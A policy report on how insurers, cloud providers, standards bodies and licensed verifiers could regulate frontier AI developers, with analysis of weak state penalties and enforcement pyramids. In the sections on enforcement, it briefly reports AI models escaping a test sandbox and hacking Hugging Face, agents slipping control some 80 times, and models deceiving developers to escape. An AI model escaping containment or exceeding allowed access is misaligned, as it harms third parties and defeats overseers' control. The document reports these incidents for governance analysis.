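# Insurers, cloud providers and standards bodies as quasi-regulators of AI developers

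## Which outside parties can regulate an AI developer, and by what means

A quasi-regulator is a non-state body that sets conditions on a company's conduct, checks whether the company meets them, and can penalise it if it does not. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The bodies that could act as their quasi-regulators are insurers, cloud providers that rent out computing power, bodies that write technical standards, and private verifiers licensed by government to assess AI companies or their models.

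Lawmakers use different criteria to define frontier developers. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and reserves its heavier duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's AI Act sets its main threshold at 10²⁵ operations. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would cover a system that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned its operator at least $500 million in the prior year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

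No federal agency in the United States licenses AI developers. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme for early government access to new models, but it explicitly withholds any authority for mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Agencies with general authority, such as the Federal Trade Commission, can still investigate developers, and states have passed laws that fill part of this gap. Curl and Rozenshtein's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) counts over 1,200 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and almost 150 enacted.

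In the European Union, the European Commission, through its AI Office, oversees general-purpose models under the AI Act, while national authorities oversee most other AI systems.

Unlike a quasi-regulator, a government agency can compel a developer that wants nothing from it. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, for example, the Department of Homeland Security could order a developer to shut a system down, and the developer would have to obey. An insurer can only bargain with a company that wants cover. Self-regulation falls outside the definition because a developer can rewrite its own safety policy, and no outsider penalizes it for a breach. A critic, such as an academic who publishes an unflattering test of a model, may seriously damage a company's reputation but isn't a quasi-regulator, because the critic doesn't provide anything the company needs and so can't threaten to withhold it.

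Under the definition used here, which is stricter than ordinary usage, a blanket exclusion of AI losses from an insurance policy is hardly regulation at all. The insurer asks for no safety measure, and a careful company loses its cover along with a careless one. The company may well become more careful once it has to bear its own losses, but that would be because of the threat of lawsuits, not anything the insurer requires. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), uses the term more broadly. It describes insurance as the most important de facto regulator of AI deployment in the United States and says that it currently regulates "by withdrawal", because insurers are securing the right to exclude AI losses from ordinary business policies.

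### Rule-maker, intermediary and target

Regulation is traditionally described as involving a rule-maker and a target that must follow the rules. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) centres on a third party, an intermediary that may monitor the target, help it comply, or supply expertise that the rule-maker lacks. The paper defines an intermediary broadly, as one that acts "in conjunction with a regulator to affect the behavior of a target" (quoted in Brès, Mena and Salles-Djelic, 2019, *Exploring the formal and informal roles of regulatory intermediaries*).

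*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments regulate AI developers through cloud providers, much as they regulate air passengers through airlines. Governments require airlines to keep records on passengers, check their identity and refuse boarding for specified violations. Under the proposal, the government would likewise make the rules, with the cloud provider as the intermediary and the developer as the target.

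The rule-maker does not have to be a state. *About this issue* (2017), the introduction to the ANNALS volume in which the model appeared, extends the model to all forms of regulation. The Marine Stewardship Council, a private programme for sustainable fishing, writes rules for fisheries, and independent auditors certify the fisheries against them. Brès and colleagues use this case to show that auditors can also influence the rule-maker. The auditors learned where the rules worked badly by applying them, and that expertise gave them a say when the Council revised the rules.

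A quasi-regulator can be a rule-maker or an intermediary. An insurer that writes its own safety conditions is a rule-maker, and an auditor it hires to check whether developers meet them is its intermediary. If the same insurer makes cover depend on a code that a legislature has adopted, the insurer is the intermediary. A company can be both at once, and this will probably be common in AI because there are few settled public rules for an intermediary to apply.

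Intermediaries also work for the targets of regulation. In *Intermediaries in Regulatory Governance* (2015), Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal recognized that both rule-makers and rule-takers engage intermediaries to reach their own goals. An AI developer pays premiums to the insurer that is supposed to improve its conduct, and it also pays fees to its cloud provider. *Enriching the RIT framework*, the concluding article of the 2017 volume, argues that because intermediaries have their own goals, it matters who selects them.

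### What the developer needs from each party

A developer needs an insurer to pay for large losses and to provide the proof of cover that business customers often demand. It needs a cloud provider for the computing power to train and run its models. It needs a standards body for an agreed description of adequate care that it can show to a court, a customer or an agency, and a licensed verifier to confirm independently that it has met such a description.

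Outside parties have power over a developer when it needs something they provide. In 2012 the United States and its European allies used financial sanctions to cut tankers carrying Iranian crude off from protection and indemnity insurance, which compensates victims of spills and collisions. Nearly all major oil ports require that cover before a ship may dock. The tankers could not unload Iranian oil, shipowners stopped taking it on, and Iran's exports plummeted, according to CSIS. The insurers had this power because the ports demanded a certificate of insurance, so even a shipowner rich enough to pay for any spill itself would have had nowhere to unload.

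Kruck (2017), in *Asymmetry in Empowering and Disempowering Private Intermediaries*, measures dependence by how essential a resource is and how easily someone else could supply it. He was writing about regulators who had come to depend on credit rating agencies, but the same measure works reasonably well for judging how strong a hold a supplier has over a company.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, disclosed many of its dependencies. Anthropic relies on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom for computing infrastructure, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the Wall Street Journal's figure of around $450 billion in cloud agreements over the next seven to ten years, most of them noncancelable, with $111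 billion going to Google and $110 billion to Amazon. Anthropic has also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceXAI, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

Computing is essential, but it is harder to judge whether any single provider is irreplaceable. Anthropic has spread its contracts, so losing one provider would hurt it but might not stop it, though capacity on this scale must be slow to find elsewhere. Providers also depend on developers. A provider that expects $110 billion from one customer has strong reasons not to cut that customer off. Some developers, such as Google and Meta, run their own data centres, so no outside provider can cut them off. This is why Heim and colleagues want any duty on cloud providers to cover computing that a company supplies to itself.

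Insurance looks weaker by the same measure. CSIS argues that for many businesses, perhaps most, an activity that nobody will insure is effectively prohibited. That is plausible for a hospital or a bank that wants to use AI, but it does not describe Anthropic, which agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully cover, according to Sellers (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The settlement is a little over one per cent of the $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments that the company held at the end of June. For a catastrophe, insurers may have no adequate cover to offer, and so none to withhold. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes the company's warning that no single insurer, and potentially not even "the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have the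 capacity to cover one. A frontier developer can pay for many ordinary losses itself and may be unable to insure the worst ones, and nobody bars it from operating without insurance, as ports bar uninsured ships. Insurers may have more influence over the developer's customers, who are less able to go without cover.

Standards bodies and verifiers control nothing that a developer needs for its own sake, so a standard has little force until someone else asks whether the developer follows it. The National Fire Protection Association, which fire insurance underwriters founded in 1896, and the International Code Council are the main private bodies that draft American fire codes. These codes have no legal force until a state or local government adopts them. According to CSIS, governments almost always do so because insurers grade each community on how rigorously it enforces the code and price their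 policies accordingly. A verifier's approval likewise becomes valuable when a law, an insurer or a large customer makes something depend on it.

### Four functions of a regulator

Any regulator, public or private, has to set rules, gather information about conduct, judge whether it complies, and impose consequences if it does not. A government agency can in principle do all of this itself. Outside parties differ considerably in how much of this they can do.

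| Party | Sets rules | Gathers information | Judges compliance | Imposes consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Yes, as conditions of cover | Yes, from applicants and policyholders | Yes | Yes, through price or refusal |
| Cloud provider | Yes, in its contracts | In part: identity and computing use | In part | Yes, by restricting service |
| Standards body | Yes | No | No | No |
| Licensed verifier | Seldom; it applies a standard | Yes, with the developer's cooperation | Yes | Only by withholding approval |

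A standards body performs only one of the four functions, so strictly speaking it is not a quasi-regulator by itself. It becomes part of one when others check compliance and penalize failure, as towns and insurers do with the fire codes. It is therefore useful to examine all these parties together, because if any function is missing, the developer can ignore the rest without losing much.

Heim and colleagues argue that cloud providers can secure AI systems, keep records, verify customers' activities and enforce rules against violators. A provider can probably tell from billing data and basic technical data whether a customer is training a large model and how much computing power the training has used. But it cannot tell what data went into the model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, unless it has direct access to the customer's code and data. A provider could therefore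 enforce a rule about the size of a training run far more easily than a rule about how safely the developer carried it out.

An insurer can ask whatever it likes before it sells a policy, but CSIS finds that insurers currently cannot see which models their policyholders run or whether the safety controls policyholders claim to have exist. Verifiers could supply this information, and CSIS recommends that governments license them partly for that purpose. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who has introduced a bill for mandatory government reviews of powerful models, accepts that outside testers can help developers but says, according to MeriTalk, that they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

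### Delegated power and market power

An outside party can get its power from the state or from its place in the market. A public authority delegates power when it gives a private body a regulatory task or attaches legal effects to that body's decisions. The European Commission does this when it asks standards bodies to write a harmonised standard. Companies that follow this kind of technical standard are presumed to comply with the law once the EU's Official Journal has cited it. A government also delegates power when it licenses verifiers. Insurers and cloud providers have market power without any such delegation, because each controls something the customer wants to buy. An insurer can refuse a customer, and a cloud provider can write conditions into its contracts.

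Brès and colleagues treat official and unofficial intermediation as two ends of a continuum, and most real cases lie somewhere between them. The tanker insurers had a strong market position long before 2012, and governments then used that position for a public purpose. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, similarly sought to make cloud providers identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but providers' right to turn customers away had never depended on it.

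Credit rating agencies are the best-studied example of private firms whose own power and delegated authority grew together. They grade borrowers on how likely they are to repay. Investors already used these ratings when financial regulators, in the United States and elsewhere, began writing them into rules that tied a financial firm's requirements to the ratings of its holdings. After the global financial crisis, many people blamed the agencies for unreliable ratings, and regulators tried to take the delegated authority back. Kruck finds that the attempt was costly and achieved little, because regulators had few substitutes for the ratings and investors kept following them regardless of the rules. He concludes that a private intermediary is harder to disempower the more power it had initially, the more authority the regulator transfers to it, and the longer the regulator relies on it.

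Applied to AI, his argument suggests a difficult choice for governments. A large cloud provider could enforce a public rule effectively from the first day because developers already depend on it, but that dependence would also make the provider hard for a government to discipline or replace. A new verification company with no business apart from its licence would be much easier to control, though it would have very little power over a developer until the government attached consequences to its approval.

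Market power also raises a problem of accountability. Insurers answer for their solvency and their treatment of customers, but nobody elected them to set safety standards, and they have no duty to weigh harms they don't have to pay for. CSIS concedes this but replies that the alternative, detailed federal legislation, has often been politically impossible or out of date by the time it passed. In cybersecurity, it argues, insurers' demands shaped companies' practices while Congress debated. This reply is fair where insurers make demands, but less persuasive for frontier AI, where many insurers have so far preferred to exclude the risk and the large cloud providers, as Anthropic warned its investors, sell competing models. A cloud provider that can cut off a dangerous customer can also cut off a rival, and outsiders might struggle to tell whether it acted for safety or for competitive advantage.

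## Why state penalties on AI developers can be weak

How much work is left for insurers, cloud providers and other outside parties depends partly on how well public enforcement does without them. Economists usually approach that question with a condition that goes back to Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A penalty deters a breach when

*p* × *S* > *G*

where *p* is the probability that the authorities detect the breach and sanction the company for it, *S* is the size of the sanction, and *G* is what the company gains from the breach. If a company can save $500,000 by skipping a required test and has a one-in-ten chance of a fine, only a fine above $5 million will deter it.

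*p* is the probability that someone notices the breach, an enforcer pursues it and a court agrees. If each step succeeds half the time, *p* is one in eight. The sanction includes the fine, legal costs, lost customers and the burden of any court order. Delay reduces it, because a company that discounts the future at 10 per cent a year values money due in five years at about 62 per cent of its face value. The condition also assumes that companies calculate rationally and are indifferent to risk, which is only roughly true.

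### One million dollars against a developer's revenue

California's SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). A large developer can be penalized for failing to publish a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report a serious incident, or not following its own published safety framework.

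The maximum penalty of $1 million equaled roughly two hours of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 and about eight minutes of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The company's revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026), and $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The latest full year in Anthropic's registration statement is 2025. American securities rules require an audit of the annual accounts in such a filing, but generally not of the quarterly ones.

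Deterrence depends on what a developer gains from a breach, which is not the same as its revenue. Suppose a developer's framework promises a test that would delay a new model by a week, and the model would add one per cent to sales. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, that week is worth about $13 million in revenue. Even if only a tenth of this were profit, the developer would gain $1.3 million by skipping the test, which is more than the maximum penalty for one violation. With a one-in-ten chance of paying that maximum, the expected penalty is only $100,000. The figures other than revenue are invented, and they probably understate the incentive to skip the test. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in that quarter, and a company willing to lose money to grow presumably values an early launch for more than the immediate profit.

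A state could allege several violations, though it is debatable how many a single skipped test would count as. It would need many to match the maximum fine under the EU's AI Act, which for Anthropic would be about $138 million, or 3% of its 2025 turnover. The EU maximum also rises as the company grows, because it is based on turnover in the preceding financial year. For a fine imposed in 2027, Anthropic's turnover from the first nine months of 2026 alone would put the maximum at almost $1 billion.

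### Current maximum penalties

New York and Illinois have settled on nearly the same penalty amounts as California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The EU figures in the table are for providers of general-purpose models.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Enforcer | Status in December 2026 |
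|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | State attorney general | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | State attorney general | **Not yet in force**; starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; up to $1,000 a day for disclosure failures | State attorney general | **Not yet in force**; starts 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
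| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | Power to fine since 2 August 2026 |

Illinois enforces a licence-like requirement with a penalty of $1,000 a day. From January 2027, a large developer generally may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. A developer that ignored this requirement for a whole year would owe $365,000 in daily penalties. The duty to publish a safety framework does not start until January 2028, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

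The American caps are low because lawmakers bargained them down. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have capped penalties at 10 per cent of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, those caps would have been $100 million and $300 million. Amendments to SB 53 cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a bill analysis for the California Legislature. New York's legislature approved penalties of $10 million and $30 million, but the amendment that the governor signed in March 2026 reduced them to $1 million and $3 million.

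### What enforcers had done by December 2026

The European Commission has the widest powers. Since August it has been able to demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model itself, and ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can fine a provider that refuses any of this. It does not appear to have fined anyone under these powers yet, but it has had them for only four months, and a fine in that time would be very quick. Under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large technology platforms, the Commission opened a case against Apple in March 2024 and took thirteen months to fine it €500 million. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

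In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, but it generally cannot fine a company for a first offence. It has to obtain an order against the company first, then seek penalties if the company breaks it.

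A day before that confirmation, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, use an outside auditor and set up a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. Its sanction in the deterrence condition is therefore zero, apart from embarrassment. A company that falsely tells the public it follows the accord could still face a claim of deception.

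State attorneys general have gone further than any federal agency. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive in June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's Office describes the suit as the first such case by a state (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). By November, at least eight states were suing the company over harm they attribute to ChatGPT, including harm to children (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

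California's own suit, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The suit followed an attack in July in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta is suing for public nuisance and unfair competition, legal claims far older than SB 53. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and no court has tested the allegations.

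California's suit against OpenAI seeks $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. At one violation per incident, the penalty would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But California courts sometimes count many more violations. In 2022 an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation, because each misleading communication could count separately. If a judge treated OpenAI's public statements about safety the same way, the total could be large.

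The fine may also be the least expensive part of the case for OpenAI. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from the conduct he describes. An order to secure every test environment and monitor every agent would cost the company more than any penalty available under SB 53.

### Where the weakness comes from

Low caps on penalties limit *S* directly, but they are easy to spot and, politics aside, easy to fix. SB 53 sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A developer that concealed a billion-dollar disaster from the state would face a maximum penalty of $1 million for failing to report it, or one-thousandth of the damage. Victims could sue for far more, but they could not recover more than the company has.

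Low detection also weakens penalties, and a higher cap does little to fix it. The three state laws share a definition of a reportable "critical safety incident", which Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, break into four categories. Three require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in order to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and also shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think the July attack arguably met the first two of these conditions but doubt that it met the last. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That seems too strong, because OpenAI designed the evaluation to measure hacking skill, not to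 provoke an escape. A deputy director of California's emergency services office told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local (2026).

The amendments that cut SB 53's maximum penalty also narrowed some of its incident categories to events that cause actual harm, lowering both *p* and *S*. A developer's incident report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the incident involved internal use of a model, according to the statutory text that Counsel Stack reproduces. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee responsible, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

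An attorney general can seek more information than a company reports, but can get it only as fast as the company answers. Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI in September. His complaint, as quoted by The Vanguard USA, describes the reply as "a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and published detailed technical and independent reports. The independent investigators, however, could examine only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had been effective.

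Slow courts weaken penalties more in AI than in most industries. California sued Johnson & Johnson in 2016, and the appeals court ruled six years later. Anthropic's revenue grew by almost half between the second and third quarters of 2026. A fixed fine that looks serious when a state files its complaint may be negligible to a company growing that fast by the time it has to pay. The company may also have long since retired the model involved.

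Most duties in the state laws concern disclosure, so some dangerous conduct falls outside the deterrence condition. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for a secure test environment. A developer that publishes a weak safety framework and follows it commits no violation, however likely an accident is. It can also relax a commitment if it publishes the change and its reasons. Raising the penalty a hundredfold would make developers write more careful documents but would not prohibit reckless tests. An audit duty like the one in Illinois helps catch developers that break their frameworks, but it does not fix a framework that is too weak. Bonta's use of nuisance law makes sense given this gap, because nuisance law concerns the danger a company creates rather than its disclosures.

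The power to halt a model matters because *G* keeps growing while a breach continues. SB 1047 would have required developers to maintain a kill switch, but SB 53 dropped that requirement. New York's attorney general may be able to obtain a court order, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, which was written before the final amendment. California is now asking for one. Both states have to go through the courts, which takes time.

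The federal government has already used export controls to take powerful models off the market. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce imposed export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers to be sure of complying, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The department later lifted the restrictions. American officials can therefore stop a model, but they have no equally fast tool designed for a developer that breaks a safety rule.

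### Why companies may comply anyway

Read strictly, the deterrence condition implies that companies will often ignore weakly enforced law. Winston Harrington questioned this in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988), which examined pollution control in the United States. Inspectors rarely visited most plants, and states seldom fined the violators they found, yet officials believed that most plants complied most of the time. Economists call this the Harrington paradox, and it is a strong reason to doubt that small fines for AI developers must fail.

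Harrington's own explanation was that a regulator can get more compliance from a small fine by watching past offenders more closely. Suppose that compliance costs a firm $600,000 a year and the maximum fine is $1 million. Under light oversight, the firm has a one-in-ten chance of inspection each year, so it breaks the rule and expects to pay $100,000 a year in fines. Once an inspector catches it, the regulator moves it into a stricter group with a one-in-two chance of inspection. The expected fine there is $500,000 a year, still less than the cost of compliance, but a firm that passes an inspection returns to light oversight. If the firm values next year's money at 90 per cent of this year's, breaking the rule permanently in the strict group costs it about $5 million. Complying until it gets out, then breaking the rule again, costs about $2.5 million, so the firm complies while it is in the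 strict group.

The mechanism is limited because the firm complies only while under strict oversight, which with these numbers is about one year in six. The mechanism also needs inspectors. New York and Illinois will triple the maximum penalty for repeat offenders, which gives a past offender more to lose, but neither state has inspectors who could visit that developer more often.

Anthony Heyes and Neil Rickman proposed another explanation in *Regulatory Dealing* (1999). A regulator that deals with a firm on several matters may overlook a breach on one in return for better behaviour on another, so it can put a good deal of pressure on firms while rarely fining them. Something similar could happen in AI, where the authorities that enforce the new statutes often have other business with the same companies. OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company, for example, was tied to an agreement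 with Attorney General Bonta. A developer in that position has reasons beyond the statutory penalties to keep the attorney general's goodwill. But outsiders can't easily tell a productive bargain from leniency.

Reputation is perhaps the most common explanation for why developers would care about public accusations even when the fine is tiny. Anthropic warned investors that government measures against it could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever their outcome, and it sells mainly to businesses, which can switch to other suppliers. Concern for reputation only discourages conduct that outsiders learn about. OpenAI disclosed its part in the July attack without a clear legal duty to do so, but Hugging Face had announced the breach five days earlier. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have been as open about an incident that no victim had noticed.

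Managers and staff may also follow rules because they agree with them. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in 2026 calling for slower development, according to Mission Local. Employees with such views can resist a breach or reveal it, which raises *p* without any work by the state. SB 53 bars retaliation against those who report dangers. Employees' influence is hard to measure, and it competes with commercial pressure from their employers.

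Some economists doubt that there was much of a paradox. Karine Nyborg and Kjetil Telle examined Norwegian pollution records in *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation* (2006) and found that firms committed many minor violations, which the authorities treated leniently, and few serious ones, for which the authorities threatened real punishment, as the ordinary deterrence condition predicts. If they are right, AI developers will probably be careless with the minor duties in SB 53 and careful about the serious ones only if someone can credibly threaten a serious sanction. Nobody yet has the inspection records to check this for AI. Harrington could at least cite officials who thought that plants were complying, whereas the chair of the responsible committee in California does not know whether developers are.

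Rare fines can still have wide effects when other companies take notice. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) found that one additional fine on an American pulp or paper mill cut the rate of violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year, mostly because other mills concluded that the regulator was serious. The few frontier developers will all be following California's case against OpenAI, so a substantial judgment could influence companies that Bonta has never sued. The mills, however, knew which pollution limits they had to meet and that inspectors would check. Unless the judgment makes clear what a safe test requires, a developer that watches OpenAI lose in court might learn only that OpenAI should have kept quieter about its incidents.

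## Regulatory pyramids and how controls escalate

Between September and November 2026, California's attorney general escalated from a subpoena to a lawsuit against OpenAI. Many regulators have more steps to choose from. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) gives the best-known account of how they should choose. It arranges a regulator's responses in an enforcement pyramid, with mild, frequent measures at the bottom and severe, rare ones at the top. The regulator should start at the bottom, move up if a firm refuses to comply, and move back down once the firm complies.

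### The layers of the pyramid

Their main example, which might suit workplace safety or nursing homes, has six layers. At the base, an inspector points out a problem and tries to persuade the firm to fix it. If that fails, the regulator sends a warning letter. The next steps are a civil penalty, then criminal prosecution, then a temporary shutdown or suspended licence. At the top, the regulator revokes the licence permanently. The lower layers are wider because most enforcement should happen there.

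A regulator needs the middle layers of the pyramid because a single drastic sanction is hard to use. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of an agency whose only real power is to take a television station off the air. Few breaches justify that, so the station can ignore the agency on everything else. Intermediate penalties also discourage stalling. A firm that expects to negotiate can save money by holding out, since it at least postpones the cost of complying and may win concessions. Holding out no longer saves money once each delay brings a heavier penalty.

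A second pyramid applies to a whole industry. The bottom layer is self-regulation, and the next is what Ayres and Braithwaite call enforced self-regulation. Under this arrangement, each firm writes its own rules, a public body approves them, and the state punishes breaches that the firm fails to address. Above that are ordinary government rules with discretionary punishment, then rules with automatic punishment. California's SB 53 falls between the bottom two layers, because the state can penalize a developer for breaking its own safety framework but no official has to approve the framework first.

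### The game between regulator and firm

The case for starting gently and then escalating comes partly from the political scientist John Scholz. In 1984 he modelled regulation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains in the short run by not cooperating, but both do worse if neither cooperates than if both do. In his example, a firm that emits sulphur either complies with the purpose of the rules each year or evades them, and the agency is either flexible or strict.

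| | Agency is flexible | Agency is strict |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm complies** | 100 tons removed; firm pays $2 million | 125 tons removed; firm pays $4 million |
| **Firm evades** | 50 tons removed; firm pays $1 million | 75 tons removed; firm pays $3 million |

A complying firm pays the most under a strict agency because it develops a cleaner production method and then must also install the scrubber the law requires.

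If the agency is always flexible, evading costs the firm $1 million and complying costs $2 million, so the firm evades and the agency removes only 50 tons a year. If the agency is always strict, evading costs $3 million and complying costs $4 million. The firm still evades, by doing the minimum the rules literally require, and the agency removes 75 tons.

Now suppose the agency is flexible in the first year, and afterwards is flexible if the firm complied the year before and strict if it evaded. Game theorists call this tit-for-tat. A firm that evades once saves $1 million that year, but returning to compliance the next year costs $4 million instead of $2 million because the agency is strict. So the firm does better to keep complying if it values next year's money at more than half of this year's. Permanent evasion has the same break-even point, since it saves $1 million in the first year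 and costs an extra $1 million every year after. The agency therefore gets 100 tons removed a year, more than under either constant policy, and the firm pays less than it would under constant strictness.

Braithwaite had reached the same strategy through interviews and fieldwork in drug companies, coal mines and nursing homes. Managers who cared only about money exploited lenient inspectors, while those who took pride in looking after patients or obeying the law resented being treated as cheats. Inspectors often can't tell in advance which kind of manager they're facing, so it makes sense to begin with persuasion and get tougher only with those who abuse it. Ayres and Braithwaite also cite Chester Bowles, who helped run American price controls in the Second World War and concluded that 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule, 5 per cent would try to evade it, and the other 75 per cent would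 obey if the threat to the dishonest 5 per cent was credible. This was an administrator's impression, but it explains why even a mostly cooperative regulator needs severe penalties.

### What escalation depends on

Scholz's figures assume that the agency notices every breach. If it notices only some, a firm that is considering a single breach will comply when

*p* × *d* × *E* > *G*

This is the earlier deterrence condition with a delayed sanction. Here *d* is what a dollar next year is worth to the firm today, and *E* is the extra cost of strict treatment next year. In Scholz's example *G* is $1 million and *E* is $2 million. If *d* is 0.9, the agency has to detect about 56 per cent of breaches. If strict treatment cost the firm an extra $20 million, detecting 6 per cent would be enough.

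A severe sanction can make up for poor detection only if the firm expects to face it soon, and a regulatory pyramid delays it. If a regulator detects one breach in ten and imposes its worst penalty on the third breach it detects, a firm can commit thirty breaches on average before receiving that penalty. At one breach every three months, that would take seven and a half years. Escalation suits problems that an inspector can see on each visit, such as a missing guardrail, much better than it suits a skipped safety test inside an AI company, unless someone has regular access to the company's records.

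The firm must also expect to meet the regulator again. Persuasion has little effect on a visitor who cheats customs once and never returns. Frontier developers are few and will probably deal with the same authorities for years, so they fit the model well here. But *d* also reflects how much a company cares about its future treatment. A developer that believes its next model will decide who wins the market may care little about how an agency treats it a year later.

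Finally, firms have to believe the regulator would use its worst sanction. In a study of 96 Australian regulators, Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky found a group with enormous powers that they hardly ever used. The Reserve Bank, for example, could take over banks. Ayres and Braithwaite call such agencies "benign big guns" and suggest that these powers help them win cooperation without open threats. They acknowledge that the data were not good enough to show whether these agencies got better results than the others.

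A regulator with weak powers may try to bluff. The sociologist Keith Hawkins found that British water inspectors, whose prosecutions led to tiny fines, stressed the humiliation of a court appearance and made punishment seem inevitable. Ayres and Braithwaite doubted that this could last long in a more litigious country such as the United States. Bluffing would be harder still against frontier developers, whose lawyers know how small the maximum fine in SB 53 is.

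### How other parties can take over

The regular contact that makes cooperation possible can also make a regulator too friendly. In Scholz's table, the agency responds to evasion because it prefers 75 tons to 50. If lobbying makes the agency care enough about the firm's costs, it may come to prefer doing nothing when the firm evades. The firm can then evade every year. A cloud provider that depends on a developer's spending has this problem from the start.

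Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy is to bring in a public interest group, such as a trade union in a workplace safety case. The group would see everything the regulator sees, join its negotiations with the firm, and have the same right to sue, so it could pursue a breach the regulator ignored. They recognize that firms might win over such a group too, so they want rival groups to be able to compete for its place.

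Neil Gunningham and Peter Grabosky gave outside parties a larger role in *Smart Regulation* (1998). Their pyramid has three sides: one for the state, one for the company and its industry, and one for third parties such as insurers, lenders, customers and campaigners. Each side has its own steps, so the state can go from advice to closing a plant, a company from retraining a manager to dismissing one, and an insurer from asking questions to refusing cover. Control can also pass from one side to another. If managers ignore an internal audit, for example, an insurer that learns of it can raise the premium, and if that fails, the state can prosecute.

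This could help where the state has no suitable sanction of its own. Braithwaite later adopted a similar idea, which he calls a pyramid of networked escalation, for weak governments. He explains in *Responsive regulation*, a summary on his website, that he did so because poor countries struggle to escalate against powerful corporations. An American state has a milder version of the same difficulty when it faces a developer with billions of dollars in quarterly revenue.

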